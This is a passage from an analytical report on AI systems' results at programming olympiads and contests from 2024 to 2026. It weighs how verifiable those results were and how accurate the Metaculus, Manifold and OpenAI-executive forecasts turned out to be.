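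Reinforcement learning added only 11 points, surprisingly little given OpenAI's results, but the training run was small, with 2,847 problems and about 40,000 attempts up to the version the researchers kept. The teacher is also a reasoning model, and if its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, as is usual, NVIDIA's model got much of the benefit by imitating it. When Ficek and colleagues skipped the imitation and applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, it gained about 19 points in 30 steps. Their figures are therefore a fair guide to what a team gains when it can learn from someone else's strong model, but they help little in explaining how the first strong reasoning models came about.

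The 177 points from GenCorrect also depended on the training before it. The original model scored 272 with 200 attempts per problem, even with every attempt counted, which is less than the fine-tuned model scored with one attempt. The trained model scored 461 with 200 attempts, slightly less than it scored using GenCorrect with 50 submissions.

*RefineRL* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on IOI 2024. The model initially scored 90 points. Reinforcement learning and a test-time procedure for refining answers each raised the score to 109 on their own. Together they raised it to 117, well short of the 128 that adding the two gains would give. Extra work at test time can apparently provide some of the same gains as training. A score of 117 is also far below a medal, which suggests that the size and quality of the starting model matter a great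 deal.

### NVIDIA's run at IOI 2026

For the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues used the larger model, with 550 billion parameters, and changed their system to maximize its score in one live run. They fine-tuned the model on solutions by GLM-5.2, a better teacher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They lacked the compute for reinforcement learning on contest problems at this size, but they started from a version that NVIDIA had already trained on tasks with checkable answers.

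They also stored the model's numbers at lower precision. This cut its single-attempt score on IOI 2025 from 59.4% of the points to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast, which allowed many more attempts within five hours. In the last round, the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200 and ran them on generated inputs to choose the final ten.

The run took place during the contest, before the problems were public. It had the contestants' time limits and 50 submissions per problem, with no internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, against a gold cutoff of 361.12 and a top human score of 498.27. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms the human score, which belonged to Xu Qiwen of China.

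The run was unofficial and unsupervised, so the claim that it followed the rules depends on NVIDIA's own account. It also used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at a time, whereas each student competes using one computer. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the resources were unequal.

The choice of problems also affected how AI systems placed. The winner of IOI 2025 scored 591.23, and Samadi and colleagues list an OpenAI score of 533.29 that year in sixth place. In 2026, a score close to OpenAI's beat everyone. According to Vietnam's education ministry, in SGGP's *Vietnam ranks among top 8 delegations at IOI 2026*, the 2026 problems were very challenging and put more emphasis on partial scores for better-optimised solutions. This emphasis probably suits a system that submits a solution, checks its score and tries to raise it. On an optimisation problem from IOI 2025, the system in *Nemotron-Cascade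 2* passed 86 points out of 100 in five rounds.

The result doesn't seem to be due to one lucky run. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran their standard five-round method on the same problems five times. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The average was higher than the top human's score, and the lowest was just below it. The live score falls within that range, so there is little evidence that the special changes for the contest helped.

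### Specialised or general-purpose?

Specialised training helps a small model. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, NVIDIA's smaller model scored higher on IOI 2025 with one attempt than the original version of the larger model, which has 18 times as many parameters. The larger model gained much less from fine-tuning, rising from 45.5% of the points to 50.7%.

But neither specialised model matched the best general-purpose ones. GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% with a single attempt, and it also beat both on the ICPC problems and LiveCodeBench Pro. Even the version trained on GLM-5.2's solutions reached only 59.4%. Ficek and colleagues don't report a GLM-5.2 score with GenCorrect, so an unmodified general model might have done better at IOI 2026 than the one they built.

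OpenAI's contest results since 2024 also favour general models. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit, according to a company statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025). GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and the experimental model solved the remaining one. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system that won the algorithm division at AtCoder's 2026 finals as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small amount of added software to use more computation at test time, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

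OpenAI says it did not train these systems for each particular competition, but a general reasoning model's ordinary training can still include a great many contest problems. The company has not published enough about either system for outsiders to check how much the added software contributed.

Still, the hand-built parts have tended to lose their value quickly. Within months, a better model using a simpler method outperformed OpenAI's elaborate strategy for o1-ioi, and NVIDIA's special preparations for 2026 added perhaps 14 points to its standard method's score. All of these systems kept a way to make many attempts and choose among them.

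## When did AI win gold at the informatics olympiad, and how was the forecast settled?

The first AI gold at the IOI can plausibly be dated to February or August 2025, and both results came from OpenAI. In February the company reported o3's score on the 2024 problems, from a test run after that contest had ended. In August it announced that a different system had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems during the olympiad. Metaculus resolved its question on IOI gold as 3 February 2025. Forecasters expected gold later than either date, but their error is two to three times as large when measured from February.

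### What the question asked for

An AI can't win an IOI medal, because contestants must be secondary-school students. The question's criteria, which a trader copied into a comment on *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, instead required a system to do well enough on "an IOI test" to earn the equivalent of gold. The test had to be from the latest IOI at the time ("previous years do not qualify"). The system was allowed five hours for each set of three problems and 50 submissions with limited feedback. It could use any amount of computing power but not the internet.

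Otherwise the official rules applied, except any that made no sense for a program, such as a rule that everyone must shake hands with a jury member. Metaculus would decide unclear cases.

The system also couldn't have had access to the problems beforehand, including in its training data, and the result had to be "reasonably verifiable". The criteria's example of verifiability was that the system should not use "any data which was uploaded after the latest competition". This is an odd example, because a cutoff for training data protects against contamination but doesn't help anyone outside the company check that the cutoff is real.

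Late in 2024, traders on the linked Manifold market argued about whether the AI had to take part in the 2024 olympiad itself, which had already finished. JonathanMannhart found the criteria unclear on this. Another trader answered that "competes" meant being tested under conditions equivalent to those for humans, so a new model's attempt at the 2024 problems in December could still count. This reading fits the wording better, and it would let companies use the 2024 problems until the next olympiad began in late July 2025.

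OpenAI's 2024 system had passed the gold cutoff, but only with 10,000 submissions per problem. A social-media post described what was apparently this method, and by 20 September 2024 a trader called Lorec had asked whether gold won that way would count. Someone replied that the IOI allows only 50 submissions per problem. Without that limit, the question could have resolved months earlier.

The other rule applied to the Manifold markets, where jack originally required the AI to be published before the olympiad it was tested on. He later required only that it use no training data from the olympiad, and he offered to compensate anyone who had already traded. Under his original rule, a gold by o3 on the 2024 problems would not have counted, because OpenAI announced o3 in December, after the contest.

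### Did o3 meet the criteria?

Metaculus very likely based its decision on *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI released in February 2025. A trader on the "before 2026" version of jack's market cited this paper as evidence that o3 had achieved gold, and someone later commented that Metaculus had resolved its question.

o3 clearly met the conditions on the score and the choice of olympiad. Its 395.64 points were about 36 above the cutoff, and IOI 2024 was still the latest contest. It also kept to 50 submissions per problem. In fact it made less use of them than a human could, since the researchers picked the programs that had used the most computation and didn't choose later submissions in response to earlier scores.

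It is less certain that o3 met the time limit. OpenAI writes that it compared its systems under "identical conditions" and followed the official rules, but it gives no running time for o3. The model made 1,024 attempts at each problem. The forecasting question set no limit on chips, and with enough of them the attempts can run in parallel, so the time needed depends mainly on the longest attempt. o3 could easily have finished within five hours.

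OpenAI's account of the run also doesn't mention internet access. This matters more for a retrospective run than for a live one, because solutions to the 2024 problems were already online. Nothing in the account suggests that o3 could search for them, but a reader has to assume that "official IOI rules" ruled out internet access.

The training cutoff and the search that OpenAI reports satisfy the contamination criterion if the company's checks were sound. However, the researchers had seen all six problems and studied how their earlier system did on them, so they could have chosen o3's selection method because it worked well on those six. This is a modest worry, because the method is so simple that there was little to adjust. But OpenAI tuned the earlier system on problems from previous olympiads, and it describes no such separate test for o3's method.

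The hardest criterion to judge is "reasonably verifiable". In February 2025 the public couldn't use o3, which OpenAI was still calling "soon-to-be-released". The company ran the test, graded it and checked for contamination itself. o3 qualifies if the developer only has to state a suitable training cutoff, as the example in the criteria suggests, but not if outsiders must be able to repeat the run.

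The gold-level result from Samadi and colleagues does much better on that stricter test, because they used an open-weight model. They reported it in 2025, after that year's olympiad, and published it in the proceedings of a major language-technology conference in July 2026. A question that required a repeatable result might therefore have resolved between August and December 2025, close to the forecasters' final median of 28 November.

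Metaculus' decision seems right under the question's wording, although it required trusting OpenAI on several points. The exact date is harder to defend. The criteria specified the date on which the system achieved the score, and a trader had pointed out that this meant the date of the evaluation, not of any announcement. OpenAI doesn't give that date, but 3 February was probably the date of the paper, so the run must have been somewhat earlier.

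A few weeks matter here because jack's "before 2025" market resolved No on 1 January, 33 days before the date Metaculus chose. If OpenAI ran the test in late December, that market should have resolved Yes.

### The 2025 olympiad

*IOI 2025* (von Düring, 2025) reports that the olympiad took place in Sucre, Bolivia, from 27 July to 3 August, with 330 participants from 84 countries. OpenAI entered a system in the online track for AI and announced the result on 11 August. The system scored 533.29, about 95 points above the gold cutoff. *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that only five human contestants did better. OpenAI says the system had the same five hours and 50 submissions as the students and no internet access.

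OpenAI disclosed that its system used several general-purpose reasoning models, none of them trained specially for the IOI. The best was the model that had reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad a few weeks earlier. A small amount of added software chose which programs to submit, using another model and a simple rule. OpenAI did not publish how many programs the models wrote, how much computation they used, what the simple rule was or how much the selection added to the score. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI also said that the system had beaten every other AI entrant, but there is no public list of the other entrants' scores.

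Contamination is much less likely in this run than in o3's because the problems were new. The researchers also couldn't have picked a selection method by seeing what worked on these problems. Other parts of the result are less secure than the term "official AI track" suggests.

The minutes of the olympiad's International Committee (IOI, 2025) describe two categories of AI entry. Staff supervised companies that took part at the contest site and could confirm that they had no internet access. For online entries like OpenAI's, verification was "only by the honour system". Online entrants had to state that nobody had verified or supervised their run for human involvement, but they could say that they had followed the time and submission limits.

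There's no evidence that anyone at OpenAI helped the system, but the IOI couldn't rule it out, and its president, Sun Teck Tan, told the national delegations so. The score itself is probably more reliable. The technical committee had added an interface for AI contestants to the olympiad's grading system, so the IOI presumably graded the programs, whereas OpenAI had graded o3's programs itself.

The arrangements were hasty. The president told the committee that the idea came up in talks with sponsors, after the committee's last meeting in March. No agreements had been signed, and only the one company on site was covered by a written protocol. Online entrants were due to start an hour after the students. The president first spoke of two online companies and later of four, according to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025). Several delegations were angry that nobody had told them.

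AI companies were also paying for the competition, and OpenAI was one of three new sponsors that the president thanked. The treasurer called the amounts substantial but said that private agreements prevented him from giving figures. The IOI had a conflict of interest, because it had to approve any announcement of results, including those by companies that paid it. Its rules for announcements were fairly strict, though. Companies had to wait a week after the closing ceremony began, so that they wouldn't draw attention away from the students, and they couldn't mention one another.

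After the contest, the IOI's scientific committee recommended that the olympiad officially accept only on-site AI results in future. In a straw poll, delegates favoured holding an AI competition by 32 to 1, and there was a strong push to accept only on-site results. By February 2026 the president wanted to hold one at that year's olympiad, but the committee had not yet agreed, according to IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026).

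OpenAI's 2025 entry would have met Metaculus' criteria at least as well as o3's run did. Neither would have counted if the question had required the IOI to supervise the AI.

### How late was the forecast?

On 21 December 2024, just after OpenAI announced o3, the median Metaculus forecast was 25 February 2026 (40 forecasters). By the time the question resolved, the median had moved to 28 November 2025 (42 forecasters). The size of the error depends on which result counts as the first gold.

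| Median forecast | If gold came on 3 February 2025 | If gold came on 11 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2026 (in December 2024) | 387 days too late | 198 days too late |
| 28 November 2025 (at resolution) | 298 days too late | 109 days too late |

The figures in the August column slightly understate the error because they use 11 August, the date of the announcement. The question was about when the AI achieved the score, and the olympiad had ended by 3 August, so each figure should be at least eight days larger.

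The difference looks bigger relative to the length of the forecast wait. On 21 December 2024, the median implied a wait of 431 days. That was almost ten times the 44 days until Metaculus' answer, but less than twice the 233 days until the August announcement.

The choice of date also determines whether gold came within the forecasters' range. The middle half of the December forecast began on 26 March 2025, and the middle half of the final forecast ran from 1 March 2025 to 17 December 2026. The February date, 3 February, falls just before both ranges, by 51 and 26 days, so forecasters had given at least a 75% chance that gold would come later than that. The August date falls well inside both ranges, though it is earlier than the median forecast.

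At least some forecasters seem to have allowed for a retrospective run and thought it would take longer, rather than expecting only a live result to count. The December forecast put a quarter of its probability before 26 March, but the 2025 olympiad did not begin until 27 July. Forecasters who expected only a live result to count should have given almost no probability to the months before it. Some of the early probability may come from forecasters drawing smooth curves that spread into months without an olympiad.

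### What happened on Manifold

The three markets that jack linked to the Metaculus question differed only in their deadlines. The prices below are for days with a dated copy, except the 2%, which is from some time between late September and the end of December 2024.

| Deadline | Price of Yes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 29% on 20 September 2024; 2% later that year | No, on 1 January 2025 |
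| Before 2026 | 84% on 31 January 2025; 87% on 23 February | Yes, on 18 April 2025 |
| Before 2027 | 86% on 12 April 2025 | Yes under its rules, given Metaculus' date |

Both prices for the first market come from its version with cash prizes. The fall to 2% made sense at the time, since OpenAI's live score at the 2024 olympiad had been far below gold and little of the year was left. One trader thought a win unlikely because AI funding was "stalling if not collapsing". The announcement of o3 in December gave people a reason to buy. A trader who had bought Yes at under 10% in November and early December bought more, hoping that someone outside OpenAI would get access to o3 and run the 2024 problems before New Year. Nobody did, and the trader sold.

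This trader was right about what the model could do. A later version of o3 reached gold on those same problems, but Metaculus' date fell about a month after the deadline. Someone judging the forecast by its outcome would group it with the forecasts of people who expected no such result for years.

The "before 2026" market is harder to read as a forecast. It had 10 traders at the end of January 2025 and 17 on 23 February. The price rose by only three points between those dates, even though OpenAI published a result in that period that settled the question. Anyone who bought at 87 on 23 February would have made a 15% profit in under eight weeks by betting on something that had already happened. The trader who eventually pointed out the o3 paper was disappointed that "nobody on manifold noticed until now". Some traders may have known about the paper and doubted that Metaculus would accept a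 retrospective run, but their comments don't mention this doubt.

The "before 2027" market had far more traders (87) but was no better. On 12 April, more than two months after the date Metaculus chose, it stood at 86%. In both markets, the price was below 100% because traders read slowly or had doubts about the rules, so the gap does not reflect how good AI was at programming.

On Manifold's market covering several olympiads, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, one trader thought the informatics olympiad was easier for AI than the mathematics one. By Metaculus' date, AI reached gold in informatics more than five months before mathematics. If only live contests count, mathematics came first by a few weeks, mostly because its olympiad was held earlier in the summer, as OpenAI used the same model for both.

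## Did AI become the best competitive programmer by the end of 2025?

OpenAI's executives predicted that an AI would become the world's best competitive programmer in 2025. By 31 December, AI systems had beaten every team at the ICPC World Finals and everyone in a four-hour heuristic contest. But five school students scored higher than OpenAI's system at that year's informatics olympiad. The strongest individuals were probably still ahead in algorithm contests, and an OpenAI system didn't beat them until July 2026.

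### What people predicted

Early in 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that o3 was about the 175th-best competitive programmer in the world and that an internal model was about 50th. He expected the company to reach first place by the end of the year.

OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, made a similar prediction on a podcast shortly before the company released o3. When the host asked when AI would automate nearly all coding and mentioned a forecast of 2027, Weil said he expected it sooner. His claim about 2025 was narrower. According to Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* (2025), he thought this was the year that, "at least by the competitive coding benchmark, AI becomes better".

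Weil also ranked o1-preview about 1,000,000th and o1 about 1,000th. These ranks are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own paper, where o1-preview is at the 62nd percentile on Codeforces and o1 is at the 89th. The figures for o1-preview imply about 2.6 million ranked people, but those for o1 imply only about 9,000. Weil may have been comparing different groups of people or different versions of the models. Either way, the climb from 1,000,000th to 175th isn't a reliable measure of how fast the models improved.

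Ratings are a better measure, and by rating o3 was far from first place. It was rated 2727, which was 1,258 points below 3985, the highest human rating at the end of 2024. o3 was rated 1,051 points above o1, and another gain of that size would have left a model about 200 points short. But OpenAI had announced o3 only about three months after releasing o1-preview, and a year seemed long enough for more than one such gain. Altman's prediction was a fairly ordinary extrapolation that assumed gains would not shrink near the top.

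Traders on Manifold broadly agreed with him at first. On 12 April 2025, the 28 traders in *Top score on codeforces by an AI model* gave "4000+" a 72% chance of being the year's best rating, and gave only about a 5% chance to a best rating under 3250. On the same day, traders in a second Manifold market, *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*, gave a 68% chance that a laboratory would announce and verify a rating above 3985 by the end of the year. These probabilities are a little inconsistent, since any rating over 4000 is also over 3985, but the second market's verification requirement could explain the gap.

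The second market, on Manifold, stood at 69% on 9 January with three traders and at 42% on 31 January with six. By 12 July, with 25 traders, it had fallen to 25%. An announcement by any laboratory could have settled the market, so the low price in July suggests that the traders knew of none. There were also less than six months left for a laboratory to make one.

Contestants who discussed the question on Codeforces gave dates ranging from 8 August 2025 to about 2045. One expected an AI to beat tourist in January 2026, and another was sure it would happen before 2030. The contestant who guessed 2045 argued that returns diminish and that becoming the top-ranked contestant is probably a thousand times harder than rising from the lowest tier to a respectable title. That may well be true of people, but the same things aren't always hard for AI systems, as o3's results on individual problems showed.

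### How a laboratory calculates a rating

Both Manifold markets allowed a laboratory to estimate its model's rating from simulated contests. The researchers give the model problems from past Codeforces rounds and count its wrong submissions. They also have to assume when it would have submitted each solution, because later solutions earn fewer points. They then find where its score would have ranked in the real standings and calculate the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish in that place.

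In a hypothetical round, four people rated 3600, 3200, 2800 and 2400 compete, and the model's score would have come second. A model rated 3400 would have chances of about 0.76, 0.24, 0.03 and 0.003 of losing to them. These add up to about 1.03, and adding 1 gives its expected place, 2.03. That is close to second, so the model's estimated rating for the round is about 3400.

Now suppose the model solves one more problem and comes first. The Elo formula gives every contestant some chance of losing, so no finite rating has an expected place of exactly first. The researchers must average this round with rounds where the model placed lower, or set an upper limit. Real rounds have far more contestants, but few are near the top. An estimate of around 4000 can therefore depend on a few very hard problems and on how the researchers treat first places.

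A contestant earns a live rating over many rounds, including bad ones. By the formula, someone rated 4000 would have an expected place of about 1.8 in a round against the ten highest-rated people on the Codeforces list of late May 2026. They would have to win such rounds regularly to stay at 4000.

A laboratory running a simulation can choose which rounds to use, which version of the model to run and how many attempts to allow. OpenAI allowed o3 more than a thousand attempts per problem. The assumed submission times can also greatly change the result, as they did for AlphaCode. In a live round nobody has to guess these times, and new problems largely remove the risk of contamination.

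If a laboratory uses the same method to simulate ratings for two models, the difference between the ratings is probably still informative. But a simulated rating of 4000 is weaker evidence that a model is the world's best competitive programmer than a 4000 earned in public.

### Second place at AtCoder in July 2025

The first major test of 2025 was AtCoder's heuristic final on 16 July, in which 12 people and an OpenAI model worked on one optimisation problem for ten hours. Four days earlier, Manifold listed the chance of an AI win at 25%.

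The AI came second, to Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the scores as about 1.812 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.655 trillion for the model, a lead of 9.5%. That margin is a poor measure of relative skill, because every heuristic problem has its own scoring scale. The course of the contest is more informative: the model led for most of the ten hours, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), and it beat the other 11 finalists.

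OpenAI competed with a model that wasn't available to the public. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes the model as specially adapted and notes that Dębiak used to work at OpenAI. The company did not name the model, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, and it also sponsored the contest. The sponsorship probably didn't affect the scores, which come from an automatic judge, but it may have helped OpenAI get its exhibition match. A company that chooses its contests can also avoid the ones it expects to lose. OpenAI's models weren't good enough to compete in that year's algorithm final, according to Understanding AI.

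### Twelve out of twelve at the ICPC World Finals

The strongest evidence for Altman and Weil's forecasts came from the ICPC World Finals, held in Baku on 4 September 2025. The best of the 139 university teams solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

OpenAI sent its programs to an official ICPC judge, who evaluated them in parallel with the students' programs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). An OpenAI researcher, quoted by Willison, said that the first submission was correct on 11 problems and the ninth on the hardest one. The eight failed submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes to a student team's total, but they did not affect the ranking because no team had solved as many problems.

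Google's system ran remotely, started ten minutes after the students, and had the same five hours. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that the system solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its total time of 677 minutes would have put it second among the student teams.

One of the ten was Problem C, which no student team solved. Liquid flows through a network of ducts into several reservoirs, and the task is to fill all of them as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. The last reservoir to fill determines the finishing time, which makes it hard to improve the settings one duct at a time.

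Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, meaning a weight for how much its filling rate should count. Once the priorities are fixed, a program can find the best settings by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller parts of the network. The system then used the minimax theorem. If x is a setting of the ducts, f_i(x) is the rate at which reservoir i fills, and the priorities w_i add up to 1, the theorem gives

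$$\max_x \min_i f_i(x) = \min_w \max_x \sum_i w_i f_i(x)$$

The left side is the fastest possible rate for the slowest reservoir. On the right, the program finds the best weighted total for each set of priorities, then finds the priorities that make this total smallest.

A pump can fill reservoir A at 2 units a minute, fill reservoir B, which is the same size, at 1 unit a minute, or split its time between them. If it spends a third of its time on A, both fill at 2/3 of a unit a minute, and any other split makes one of them fill more slowly. If A's fill rate is weighted by w and B's by 1 − w, the highest possible weighted total is the larger of 2w and 1 − w. This is smallest when w is 1/3, where it is also 2/3.

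The best total forms a bowl when plotted against the priorities, so a program can find the bottom by ternary search. The search compares two points that divide a range into thirds, discards the third beyond the worse point, and repeats. With several reservoirs, Gemini nested these searches. The code is fairly short once someone thinks of using priorities, but they don't appear in the problem statement. Gemini had a solution within half an hour.

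Both companies had advantages over the students. Several Gemini agents worked on each problem, ran their programs and revised them based on one another's attempts. OpenAI's system could also run code, but had no internet access. A student team has three people and one computer. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes a statement that humans and AI had the same hidden tests, time limits and hardware. The hardware seems to mean the machines that judged the programs, since the companies were free to use far more computing power to write them.

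The ICPC confirmed that Google's submitted solutions were correct but did not check the system that produced them. Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* reports that Google and OpenAI are also among the contest's sponsors. The claim that no human helped depends mostly on the companies' word.

The result also doesn't show that OpenAI had the best competitive programmer in the world, because the ICPC is a contest for students. OpenAI says the same models had earlier competed at the informatics olympiad, where five people beat them. Google made a more modest claim about its own system. Lin and Cheng conclude from internal tests on the 2023 and 2024 finals that a similar version performed as well as the world's top 20 competitive programmers. Tenth place on the May 2026 Codeforces list required a rating of 3376, so the rating for a position around twentieth would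 be well below 4000.

### A contest win for $1,300

On 14 December 2025, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 people. Sakana AI calls this the first known win by an AI agent in a major optimisation contest held in real time.

The four-hour problem was about producing apples. Contestants could buy machines that made apples, machines that made those machines, and so on, and had to plan which to upgrade over 500 steps. A greedy program, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment, may never buy a machine that makes other machines, because that machine produces no apples right away. Sakana's agent dealt with this by assigning a value, which it called "virtual power", to machines that weren't yet running, as if they already were.

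The agent then improved its plan by simulated annealing, which makes repeated random changes. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse plan, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck with one that no small change can improve. The agent's version could also rebuild large parts of a plan at once. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, thought this probably gave it the advantage. The strategic choice was which series of machines to invest in, and a program that changes one purchase at a time can hardly ever switch series.

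Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models and was stunned by the result. He still thought people did better on the greedy part, and that the agent's advantage was the overwhelming number of things it could try. The agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which cost about $1,300 in total. No human contestant can test ideas at that rate, but the cost is small compared with what the largest laboratories can spend.

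By the end of 2025, Sakana's agent had won a contest, after entering earlier ones live, by special permission, without winning. Sakana calculated a rating of 2592 from the agent's full record, which corresponds to 66th place among active users. The agent's results therefore matched a forecast that an AI would win a contest, but not a forecast that an AI would be ranked first.

### Two wins at AtCoder in July 2026

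In July 2026 OpenAI won both AtCoder finals. The first, the heuristic final, lasted two days. The organisers picked a problem they thought would favour people, but Dębiak wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score, although he told Understanding AI that this was hard to predict.

The algorithm final is a better test of the 2025 predictions because its problems have exact solutions and its 12 human finalists were among the best in the world. It lasted seven hours and had five problems, which AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists as worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system scored all 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, which matches the total for problems A, B and D, and no human solved C or E.

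The Decoder reports that after two hours, OpenAI's winning system had failed several times on both D and E, though no human had solved more than one problem by then. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Each wrong submission added only five minutes of penalty time, which AtCoder uses to break ties, so the failures didn't reduce its score. That rule suits a system that can keep producing new attempts, but it applied to people as well. The larger inequality was in computation, because OpenAI's system included software for using more of it during the contest. OpenAI was also the sponsor again.

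OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said during the broadcast that six months earlier the company could not have solved most of these problems. If so, its system in January 2026 would have solved at most two of the five. The two easiest were worth 1,800 points together, far below the runner-up's 4,300. Minaiev was speaking offhand about problems he had only just seen, but he is a former ICPC world champion and had no obvious reason to understate his employer's earlier models. His remark suggests that OpenAI did not have the world's best algorithm contestant at the end of 2025.

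### Perfect scores from models on sale

OpenAI had a special setup at AtCoder, and NVIDIA used hundreds of chips for its unofficial win at IOI 2026 in August. By October, companies were selling models that could do at least as well on olympiad problems with much less help.

On 12 October 2026, Vals AI listed two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, that had solved all 18 IOI problems from 2024 to 2026. Each ran in a general-purpose coding agent with the problem statement, a sample test and a compiler. Neither model had internet access or received a score before its final answer, whereas students may submit 50 times and see their results. Astra averaged about 32 minutes and $6.50 per problem, and Argon averaged about 24 minutes and $5.31.

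Several other models also beat the top student on the 2026 problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each averaged 511 points out of 600 (85.17%), while the best human score was 498.27. The models' task was easier in one respect, because they did not have to work through three problems in a single five-hour session, as the students did.

These were retrospective runs, so contamination could have raised the scores on the older problems, but it is unlikely to explain all of those scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got full marks on the 2026 problems, which came out after its training, but averaged about 81% on the 2024 and 2025 problems. If it had just memorized old solutions, it should have scored higher on the older problems.

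There is no second ICPC comparison yet, because the "2026" finals haven't taken place. The organisers originally announced them for November 2026 but now give the dates as 4 to 9 April 2027.

### When AI passed each bar

| Bar | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| More problems solved than any ICPC finals team | 4 September 2025 | OpenAI; same five hours as the students, computation not limited to one computer |
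| First place in a live AtCoder heuristic contest | 14 December 2025 | Sakana AI; 804 people, four hours, about $1,300 |
| First place in the AtCoder heuristic final | July 2026 | OpenAI; exhibition match, two days, OpenAI sponsored the event |
| First place in the AtCoder algorithm final | July 2026 | OpenAI; exhibition match, 12 human finalists, no internet, OpenAI sponsored the event |
| Higher score than every student at the IOI | August 2026 | NVIDIA; live but unofficial and unsupervised, up to 760 chips |
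| Full marks on three years of IOI problems | By 12 October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon; after the contests, no feedback from the judge |

Altman's prediction of first place was too early, probably by about seven months. He meant a ranking of the world's best individual programmers, and the evidence from AtCoder suggests that OpenAI wasn't at the top of such a ranking by December. The ICPC result came close to fulfilling the prediction, and someone considering only that contest could say he was right.

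Weil's prediction is harder to judge because he didn't name the benchmark. If any major contest counts, his prediction came true in September. If he meant the ranking that put o3 at 175th, which is the more natural reading, he was wrong for the same reason as Altman. He was right that 2027 was too late a forecast for contests.

The two rating markets depended on a Codeforces rating, which an AI doesn't get by winning at the ICPC or AtCoder. The contest results make a true rating above 3985 in 2025 look unlikely, but they don't rule out that a laboratory could have calculated one from favourable simulations, which both markets might have accepted. The AI came second in the July 2025 AtCoder final, so the traders who bet against a win in that market were right.

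The contestants' closest guess was January 2026, about six months before the algorithm final. The guess of 8 August 2025 was about eleven months too early, and the guess of 2045 was nearly two decades too late.

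## How accurate were the forecasts, and what explains the errors?

The errors went in both directions. Metaculus users expected olympiad gold later than it came, while the executives and traders who expected an AI to be the world's best competitive programmer by the end of 2025 were too early. A panel of experts forecasting in the last weeks of 2025 also underestimated AI progress. The panel's forecast is the easiest to check because it was a percentage score on a public benchmark.

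### The expert panel and the Hard problems

*LiveCodeBench Pro* is a benchmark of problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, each copied while the contest is still running, before any solutions appear online. At its launch in 2025 it had 584 problems, sorted by difficulty rating into Easy (up to 2000), Medium (2000 to 3000) and Hard (above 3000). More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve a given Hard problem, and sometimes nobody solves it during the contest.

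All 20 models in the launch results scored 0% on the Hard problems. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the Easy problems and 53.5% of the Medium ones. Each model had one attempt per problem and no outside tools, whereas OpenAI allowed 1,162 attempts per problem for o3.

Olympiad medallists also labelled every problem by the kind of thinking it needs. The models did well when a problem called for standard techniques or a long derivation, but most had ratings below 1500 on problems that depend on one insight. In one of these, two players take turns repainting a row of cells, and the task is to work out who wins. The program takes about twenty lines once the solver notices that a table of values for long rows repeats every 34 entries. These results gave readers in 2025 good reason to expect slow progress on the Hard tier.

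The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, put the question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also has 60 "superforecasters", according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Most of these superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government tournament on predicting world events. Members of the public answer the same questions.

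Panelists give a central estimate and a range for most quantities, and they write out their reasons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the usual weaknesses of expert surveys as framing effects, selection bias and anchoring on a number that respondents have just seen. Surveying the same people each month lets researchers see who changes their mind and whether they were right to, but it doesn't remove these weaknesses.

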